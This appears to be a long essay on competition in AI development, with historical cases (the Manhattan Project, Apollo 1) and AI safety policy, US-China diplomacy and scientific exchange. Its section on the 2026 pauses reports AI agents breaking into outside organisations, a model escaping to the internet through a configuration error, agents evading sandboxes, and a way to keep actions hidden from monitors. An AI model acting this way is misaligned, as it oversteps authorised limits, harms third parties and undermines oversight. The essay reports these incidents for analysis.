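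Defence research also seems to encourage companies to spend more of their own money on research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, 2025) used data on industries across developed countries and on individual French companies. Governments usually change their defence budgets for military reasons, which have little to do with an industry's prospects, so these changes help to separate cause from effect. When government funding of research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, private research there rose by roughly 5 per cent. Modest productivity growth followed the extra research.

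Moretti and colleagues also found that private research increased in the same industry in other countries. A government that funds research to get ahead of a rival may therefore speed up the rival's research too, which moves the field forward faster but makes it harder to gain a lead.

All three studies measure the effect of research spending. Rivalry matters in them because it persuaded governments to spend. A government that spent as much on the same research for another reason should expect similar results.

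### A race that continued without the rival

The atomic bomb and the Apollo 1 fire are the two cases people cite most often when warning about racing. A single case can disprove a claim that something never happens, and its records can show why people acted as they did, but it cannot show how often something happens or what would have happened without the race.

The American bomb project began out of fear of a German one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, which eventually cost about $2 billion. To save time, the project developed several methods of producing bomb material in parallel, without waiting to find out which was best. It tested a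 bomb within three years.

By then Germany had long stopped being a serious competitor. German officials had decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to build a bomb, but the Americans did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found a leading German physicist's papers, which showed that German research was still at an early stage. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, recalled in his memoir *Alsos* (1947) telling an army officer how relieved he was that the Americans might not have to use their own bomb. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

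Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified at his security hearing in 1954 that its scientists had never worked harder to speed up work on the atomic bomb than in the months after Germany surrendered. He also recalled great pressure to test the bomb before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. The test took place on 16 July 1945, the day before the conference opened.

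The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, once it was clear that Germany had given up its bomb project. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he explained why hardly anyone followed him. Some of his colleagues wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some were afraid of damaging their careers.

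Momentum only partly explains why the Manhattan Project continued after Germany was out of the race. The war against Japan was a real reason to go on, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. By late 1944 the project also had a huge workforce and scientists who wanted to see the result. The case shows that a race can continue after the rival drops out, which matters for the argument over whether China is racing to build AGI. Even conclusive evidence that it is not might do little to slow American companies, which compete with each other and have investors to satisfy.

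### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch-pad rehearsal in the spacecraft meant for the first crewed Apollo flight. NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board reported that April that it could not identify the exact source of the fire, but thought an electrical fault was the most likely cause. The cabin contained a lot of flammable material and was full of pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket was unfuelled.

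The board found signs of hurry. When the manufacturer, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering changes were unfinished, and engineers ordered another 623 afterwards. The board criticised the design, workmanship and quality control. It thought the Apollo team had been so absorbed in the difficult problems of space travel that it neglected ordinary questions of crew safety.

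However, the board did not list the deadline or the Soviet rivalry among the causes. In a 1965 review of North American, General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, had complained of delays, rising costs and poor quality. A Senate committee examined the review and concluded in its January 1968 report that these problems had not led to the fire. The clearest statement that the schedule was to blame comes from Gene Kranz, a flight director. In his memoir, *Failure Is Not an Option* (2000), he recalls telling his staff a few days after the fire that they had all been too keen to keep to the schedule and had ignored problems they saw every day.

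Kranz knew the programme from the inside, but an accident makes earlier compromises look more reckless than they seemed at the time. The most dangerous decision was to use pure oxygen. NASA had already done so in its Mercury and Gemini spacecraft, partly because it made them lighter and simpler, and no crew had been harmed. Schedule pressure probably contributed to the unfinished work and made it harder to stop and reconsider. Overconfidence after years without a fire may have mattered just as much, and a programme with no rival could have become overconfident too.

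Secrecy between the rivals may have removed one warning. In March 1961 a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in a chamber filled with oxygen-rich air, and the Soviet government concealed the accident until 1986. Knowing about it might have made the Americans more careful, but NASA had not changed its procedures after American researchers had fires in their own oxygen chambers during the 1960s.

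After the fire, NASA flew no astronauts for 21 months. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad. Apollo 11 still landed within Kennedy's deadline, so there had been time for these precautions all along. The Americans also lost less of their lead than they could have expected, because the Soviet Union stopped its own crewed flights for 18 months after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967, when the parachutes of his new spacecraft, Soyuz 1, failed.

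## How AI developers and governments have behaved under competition

AI developers halted some of their work after accidents in 2026, as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire, though most of these pauses lasted days or weeks. Several times before then, developers had shortened tests or weakened promises, and they or their staff had named competitors as a reason.

### Less time for testing

In April 2023, the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* quoted an internal email from Sam Schillace, a senior technology executive at Microsoft. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things Microsoft could fix later, because the first company to offer a new kind of product often wins for good. This reasoning makes some sense for faults that a developer can repair after release, but none for permanent harm.

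In 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in new models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper linked the change to competitive pressure. A person testing OpenAI's o3 model said the company wanted it out faster because demand had grown.

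OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. This may well be true, since a computer can run tests overnight that once took people weeks. But automated tests work best for dangers that are already known, and the late discoveries in GPT-4 suggest that some dangers take time to find.

The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and none of them could have known how long OpenAI would have tested o3 without rivals. Hill and Stein could compare biologists who were racing with publicly funded groups that had little interest in being first. OpenAI has no such comparison group, because every frontier AI developer has rivals.

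### Promises with exceptions for competitors

Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The policy still lets OpenAI's standards fall towards those of the least careful developer.

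Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its precautions might protect society only if other developers took comparable ones. In October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

In February 2026, Anthropic released its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which dropped its earlier promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company cited a "collective action problem". If one developer paused and the others did not, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

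Anthropic also publicly blamed competition for its decision to drop its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

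Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of the new policy that it had become hard to tell whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such a trial ended. A single company also could not implement some of the security measures in the old policy. Anthropic cited a RAND study which found that the highest level of protection against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

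Anthropic also complained that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. If so, rivalry between countries indirectly weakened the company's promises, because it made governments less likely to pass a law that would bind its competitors too.

The new policy includes three promises that depend on what competitors do. "Highly capable" models are, roughly, those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

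| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if necessary |
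| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic makes no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that most worries opponents of racing. It does promise to use a clear lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes a leader would. But that promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead, and companies hide their newest models from each other. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still included a section on competitors.

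The change did not make Anthropic's existing models less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* found that the company had not lowered any precaution already in place, although the writers' first reaction was rather negative. Anthropic's account of the old policy also doesn't mention any pause caused by the promise. Its main effect was to push the company to build better safeguards before launching a model, which Anthropic counts as a success.

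The damage to trust may matter more, because a company that has withdrawn one promise will find it harder to persuade rivals that it will keep the next. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals often hold back only if each expects the other to do the same. A board member defended Anthropic's new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the old policy as that kind of commitment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave the company credit for abandoning the commitment openly instead of waiting to break it quietly.

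### Safety practice in Chinese laboratories

Chinese law requires AI developers to do some testing. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots and assess their security. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of those it ought to refuse. These rules mostly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial violations, so a model could pass and still help a skilled attacker break into a computer network.

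Chinese companies have published much less on catastrophic risks. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments that covered testing by simulated attackers. A year later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) safety grades in the D range. Meta and xAI were in the same range, and no company did better than a C+. The institute relies heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes little will get a poor grade.

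In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre is part of a government that wants customers to choose American models, but other researchers can download DeepSeek's model and check that result.

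None of this shows whether competition is the cause. A Chinese laboratory may have weak safeguards because it is hurrying to catch up, because it has few safety staff, or because its managers don't think the danger is serious. An account of broken promises will also make American developers look worse than they are compared with companies that have made few detailed promises and so have few to break.

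### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic meanwhile disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

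| Developer | What it stopped | What had happened | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same attack | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks for the training environments |
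| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use by its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Release shelved |

Each decision followed an incident or a bad test result at the company that made it. California and New York required developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains, but these rules did not require anyone to stop training. There is also no sign that the companies agreed to pause together.

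Competitors kept releasing models during OpenAI's 11-day pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. Both companies must have started work on these models long before, so neither launch was a response to the pause. Outsiders can't tell whether any company trained faster or hired more people because of the pause, since companies don't publish such records.

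By most standards, the pauses delayed progress only slightly. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 11 days of lost progress would come to less than half a point, while the American lead over China is about 8 points. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run.

During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet while hiding its activity from the company's monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

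Eleven days of deliberate searching uncovered dangers that OpenAI's normal work had missed. This suggests that the company had been spending too little time on security, whether or not competition was the reason. In a review earlier in the year, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

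The pauses are evidence against the strongest claim about racing, that no company will ever stop while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence that companies will give something up to protect other people, because OpenAI and Anthropic also had selfish reasons to pause. A company whose agents break into other companies' systems can expect lawsuits, investigations and worried customers.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters described in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), is a better example of restraint. The company probably lost some sales while Anthropic and Google had new models to offer. Even so, few businesses would want to pay for an agent that does things they have not authorised.

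### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

Before the first pause, employees of the frontier companies had made a broader request in a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total later passed 1,300, according to the think tank IFP. The signatories did not ask their own employers to stop first, which fits the view inside these companies that one developer cannot usefully slow down alone. It is also easier for employees to sign a letter that asks the government to act than one that asks their employer to stop.

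In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always tried to do safety research alongside its other work, but that this was no longer enough: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He was worried about AI's growing role in building its successors and about the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved in the same way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

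Amodei's proposal has three stages. Developers would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check training as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, starting with narrow measures such as bans on certain dangerous uses. Amodei considered a broad international limit on speed much harder to achieve, because a country could gain so much by breaking it.

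Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. It could not carry out the second stage alone, and companies that agreed to delay their products might break competition law. Amodei recognised that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

The replies from other companies were warm but mostly vague. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, resisted the idea, according to The Brussels Times (2026). Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse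 models over safety and security concerns.

The division follows commercial interests fairly closely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. A slowdown tends to preserve the existing ranking, which suits the leader better than companies trying to catch up. Nvidia sells chips to all the competitors. But Musk supported the proposal although xAI was not ahead, and Amodei's fears could be sincere even if a slowdown would also profit Anthropic.

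In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them. He had already supported regulation in September, but because passing laws takes time, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in parallel. A law would avoid the main weakness of a voluntary pause because it would also bind competitors.

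### When rivalry raises standards

Competition can make developers more careful. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and claims some success, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. They might have done so anyway, since governments and the public had become much more worried about AI that year.

In his November essay, Amodei described how Anthropic can influence its rivals through hiring. When someone accepts a job there because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Replying in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates just tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic has to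 build ever more powerful AI to have this influence, which encourages its rivals to do the same. On this view, Anthropic makes the race both faster and more careful, and the total danger could rise or fall.

Good behaviour of this kind is easy to miss. Journalists are unlikely to hear about a company that spends an extra month on testing, since it may never mention it, whereas testers at a company that cuts a month may complain to a newspaper. But companies also have good reason to hide their carelessness, so reported cases don't show which kind of conduct is more common.

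The reasons people give for moving quickly or slowly are unreliable. Managers who want to save money on testing can blame competitors, and a company that is well ahead can present a convenient slowdown as caution. A company's behavior when its stated reason no longer applies is more informative. If Anthropic had clear evidence of a large lead and still did not delay, competition would look like an excuse for dropping its old promise. A delay would make its explanation much more believable.

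### Washington and the White House Accord

The American government declined to slow the companies down. After Amodei's essay, President Trump argued that the country must not lose its lead. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they created but still thought it important to stay ahead.

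On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It does not limit how fast the companies can develop AI.

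An audit can still be useful without a speed limit, because if all six companies undergo one, none gains an advantage by refusing. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own procedures has no reason to object if those procedures let the company go as fast as possible. The Accord thus covers much of the first stage of Amodei's plan but none of the second stage's limits on progress. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

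European leaders were more sympathetic to slowing down but had less influence. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing on 16 September, and eight EU countries backed a call at the United Nations to control frontier models. The Brussels Times observes that Europe already has rules on testing models and reporting incidents, but few frontier models to apply them to.

### Beijing's reply and the talks that followed

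Amodei's proposal gave Chinese officials little reason to join a slowdown. He paired it with tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on the distillation of American models, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. The Foreign Ministry dismissed the American debate as fear-mongering, and the *Global Times* called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". The Brussels Times adds that China would be accepting a limit just as its advantages were growing, since it is narrowing the gap and expanding its electricity supply much faster than the United States.

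The two governments nevertheless announced a dialogue on AI on 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, along with a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both versions of the agreement. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". Both described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither government agreed to slow down.

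An incident channel is easier to agree on than a limit on speed because it doesn't require either country to slow down. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, a quick warning might stop Chinese officials from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. IFP wants the dialogue to also produce joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and ways to verify that each side follows them.

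Bessent described his hopes in more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls and restricted remote access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

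Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

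Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general and refers only to keeping AI under human control. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements concern how armed forces use AI, so they don't limit the speed of research, and either country would struggle to check that the other was complying.

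In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. When the leaders met, the governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

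## Scientific exchange across borders and what happens when it is cut

American and Chinese scientists still read each other's papers and write some together, although politics has made contact harder since about 2016. The clearest evidence of how a nearly complete break affects research comes from the First World War. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that scientists who had depended on the best work from enemy countries published less after 1914 and had fewer new ideas that inventors later used.

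### The break of 1914

World War I delayed foreign journals and stopped most international conferences. Afterward, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues in Germany and its former allies until 1926 to punish them for helping the war effort. Nine of the 24 participants at the first Solvay Conference in physics, in 1911, had come from those countries. None of the participants in 1921 or 1924 did, according to VoxEU's *The importance of frontier knowledge for the generation of ideas*.

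Iaria and colleagues used the references in 160 leading journals to measure the break. The share of citations going to the other side's recent research fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations of research from home. Scientists cited the other side's pre-war papers about as often as before, so they probably left out the newer work because they had not seen it, rather than out of hostility.

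The economists then looked at who suffered. American biochemists had relied heavily on Germany, and 32 per cent of their citations of leading research went to the countries that would soon be on the other side. For American biologists the figure was only 6 per cent. A general wartime disruption of American universities should have harmed both groups about equally, so a larger fall among the biochemists points to the loss of German research. Iaria and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 8,734 scientists across many countries and fields:

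papers in a year = scientist effect + year effect + effect after 1914 of having relied on the enemy's best research + effect after 1914 of having relied on allies' best research + other controls + error

The scientist and year effects serve the same purpose as the company and period effects in the study of Chinese police contracts. The baseline is a scientist who had relied on leading research from their own country.

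After 1914, American biochemists each published about 0.15 fewer papers a year than a comparison with biologists predicts, a fall of roughly a third. Italian physicists, who had been among the most dependent on research from the other side, saw their output fall by 55 per cent. The gap between dependent scientists and the rest had not closed by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

A count of papers is a poor measure of their value, so the economists also counted words that a scientist was the first to use in a title, such as "isotope". They searched for these words in American patents granted 15 to 30 years later. "Magnetron", the name of a device later used in radar and microwave ovens, appeared more than 9,500 times.

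The table gives the estimated falls, in standard deviations, for a hypothetical field that had taken all its citations from the enemy's leading research, compared with one that had taken them all from leading research at home. Real fields depended much less on enemy research, so their losses were much smaller. For American biochemists, the fall was about 0.1 standard deviations in papers, 0.07 in new words and 0.05 in words that patents later used.

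| Outcome | Relied on the top 1% of research | Top 3% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals | 1.73 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| New scientific words | 1.23 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Later use of those words in patents | 1.13 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

For the same degree of dependence, losing access to the top 1 per cent of research reduced the number of papers by about twice as much as losing access to the top 3 per cent. The ratio is uncertain. The estimate of 1.73 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0, and the ratio is only about 1.5 in the strictest comparison, between scientists in the same discipline and alliance. But losing the top 1 per cent had the larger effect on all three outcomes, which suggests that a small number of papers matter far more than the rest. An AI company that publishes hundreds of ordinary papers but keeps its three best ideas secret may therefore slow its rivals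 more than its publication count suggests.

The results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. In the United States, where there was no fighting, fields that had relied on the other side's research also fell behind.

The study has two limits as a guide to the present. It compares some scientists with others, so it cannot show how much science slowed worldwide. And in 1914 knowledge travelled on paper by ship and rail, whereas a researcher in Beijing can now read a Californian paper the day it appears. The economists think the main difficulty today is finding the important papers among millions. Meeting the people who do the best work helps with that, so limits on travel could still be harmful even when every paper is free to read.

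### What tension with China did to American science

Relations between the United States and China began to worsen around the 2016 presidential election. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to 77 cases, many against scientists of Chinese origin. That year the State Department also shortened some visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields. The government closed the initiative in 2022.

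*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses public CVs and a large database of papers to study science and engineering up to 2019. It infers ethnicity from names and uses a different comparison group for each question.

| Group | Compared with | Change from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnically Chinese students starting doctorates | Other doctoral students | 15% less likely to choose the United States |
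| Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities | Other graduates | 4% less likely to take a first job there |
| Chinese teams' citations of American papers | Their citations of British papers | Share of references 6.5% smaller |
| American teams' citations of Chinese papers | British teams' citations of them | No clear change |
| Researchers in China who relied on American work | Researchers there who relied on British work | No clear change in output |
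| Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States | Similar researchers there | About 8% fewer papers |

Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States lost most. They published less and were 10 per cent more likely than similar colleagues to stop publishing altogether. Most students who stayed away from the United States went to other English-speaking countries rather than staying in China, and the drop in numbers was steepest among graduates of the best universities.

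Formal rules don't explain all of this, because the changes began before the 2018 measures. Output also fell among ethnically Chinese researchers with no Chinese co-authors, grants or previous addresses, and among people with Chinese surnames and Western first names, many of whom probably grew up in America. Flynn and colleagues conclude that many people acted because they feared hostility. They also note that ethnically Chinese professors may have depended more on students from China, so having fewer students could explain some of the lost output.

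The absence of a clear loss in China offers Beijing only limited reassurance. The comparison covers two groups of researchers in China, so it would miss any harm that affected both. The break was also far milder than in 1914. Chinese teams cut the share of their references going to American papers by 6.5 per cent, compared with 85 per cent in the earlier break. They cut back most on recent leading work, which the earlier study found to be the most valuable kind. The data stop after four years, when many projects begun before the tension would still have been producing papers.

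*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024) did find harm in China. After the China Initiative began, Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans produced papers of lower average quality and had weaker co-authors. The two results are compatible, because losing an American co-author means losing that person's skill and advice, but researchers who only relied on American papers can still read them.

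### Investigations of medical researchers

In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities about scientists who had not declared foreign support. By July 2021 its investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90 per cent of the disclosed cases concerned China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the investigations' effect on 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, comparing them with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors came only from other countries.

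From 2019, the scientists with Chinese ties published 2.1 per cent fewer medical papers than expected from the comparison, and citations of their medical papers fell by 10.1 per cent. They published slightly more outside medicine, so their total output fell by only about 1 per cent. The effects were larger for Asian scientists and for fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese collaborators.

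The fall in citations may overstate the loss of quality. Flynn and colleagues found that teams in China were citing American work less, and scientists with former co-authors in China probably had more readers there to lose. Their papers could have been as good as before and still received fewer citations. The pandemic also makes the fall harder to interpret, although citations began to decline in 2019.

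Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, who described losing NIH money, students and collaborators. Several had become reluctant to start projects with colleagues in China and had moved to other topics, which took time to learn. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats such changes of topic as a way of adapting. The fields most affected by the investigations also grew more slowly in both countries, though this is only a correlation. *Pandora's Box* reports that the director of the NIH later acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

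Together, these studies suggest that a country can slow part of its own research by making foreign-born scientists feel unwelcome. They don't assess the benefits of the policies, and a count of papers would not show whether the investigations prevented thefts of valuable research.

### AI papers with authors in both countries

International collaboration in AI research grew for most of this century and then declined. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They date the peak to between 2017 and 2021 and describe the years since as a "strategic bifurcation". ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* puts the peak of US-Chinese collaboration across critical technologies in 2019 and links the decline to American security policies, especially the China Initiative. The pandemic stopped most travel soon afterwards, so policy probably explains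 only part of the decline. The United States is still China's largest research partner.

Joint papers by American and Chinese institutions are now a small part of leading AI research. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025. The magazine WIRED found authors from institutions in both countries on 141 of them, or about 3 per cent, about the same share as the year before.

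Counting collaborations by institution misses many research ties between the United States and China, because many AI researchers in the United States come from China. Roughly half of the papers at NeurIPS in 2025 came from researchers with a Chinese academic background, according to an analysis by The Economist cited in WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. Someone who studied in Beijing and now works in California counts as American in a table of institutions but may still discuss research with old classmates.

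Chinese institutions no longer need American partners to do well at such conferences. Tsinghua University had 390 papers at NeurIPS in 2025, more than any other institution or company. AI World analysed all the accepted papers and reports that Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers. If the top 1 per cent of research matters most, American researchers now have more to lose from a break in exchange with China than they did ten years ago.

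### Who moves and who stays

American AI companies and universities depend heavily on people who studied in China. In 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics*.

Most Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in the United States seem to have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still working at one in 2025, and they describe this reliance on Chinese talent as an enduring American strength.

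That is good evidence against a mass return to China, but it concerns people who had already built careers in America, so it can't show how many talented students never came. Flynn and colleagues found a much bigger change in where students started their doctorates than in where graduates took their first jobs. The United States could therefore keep nearly all its established researchers and still run short of new ones in the 2030s.

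American policy towards Chinese students has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or studying in critical fields. Three months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. Students considering a five-year doctorate therefore cannot know which policy will apply while they are enrolled.

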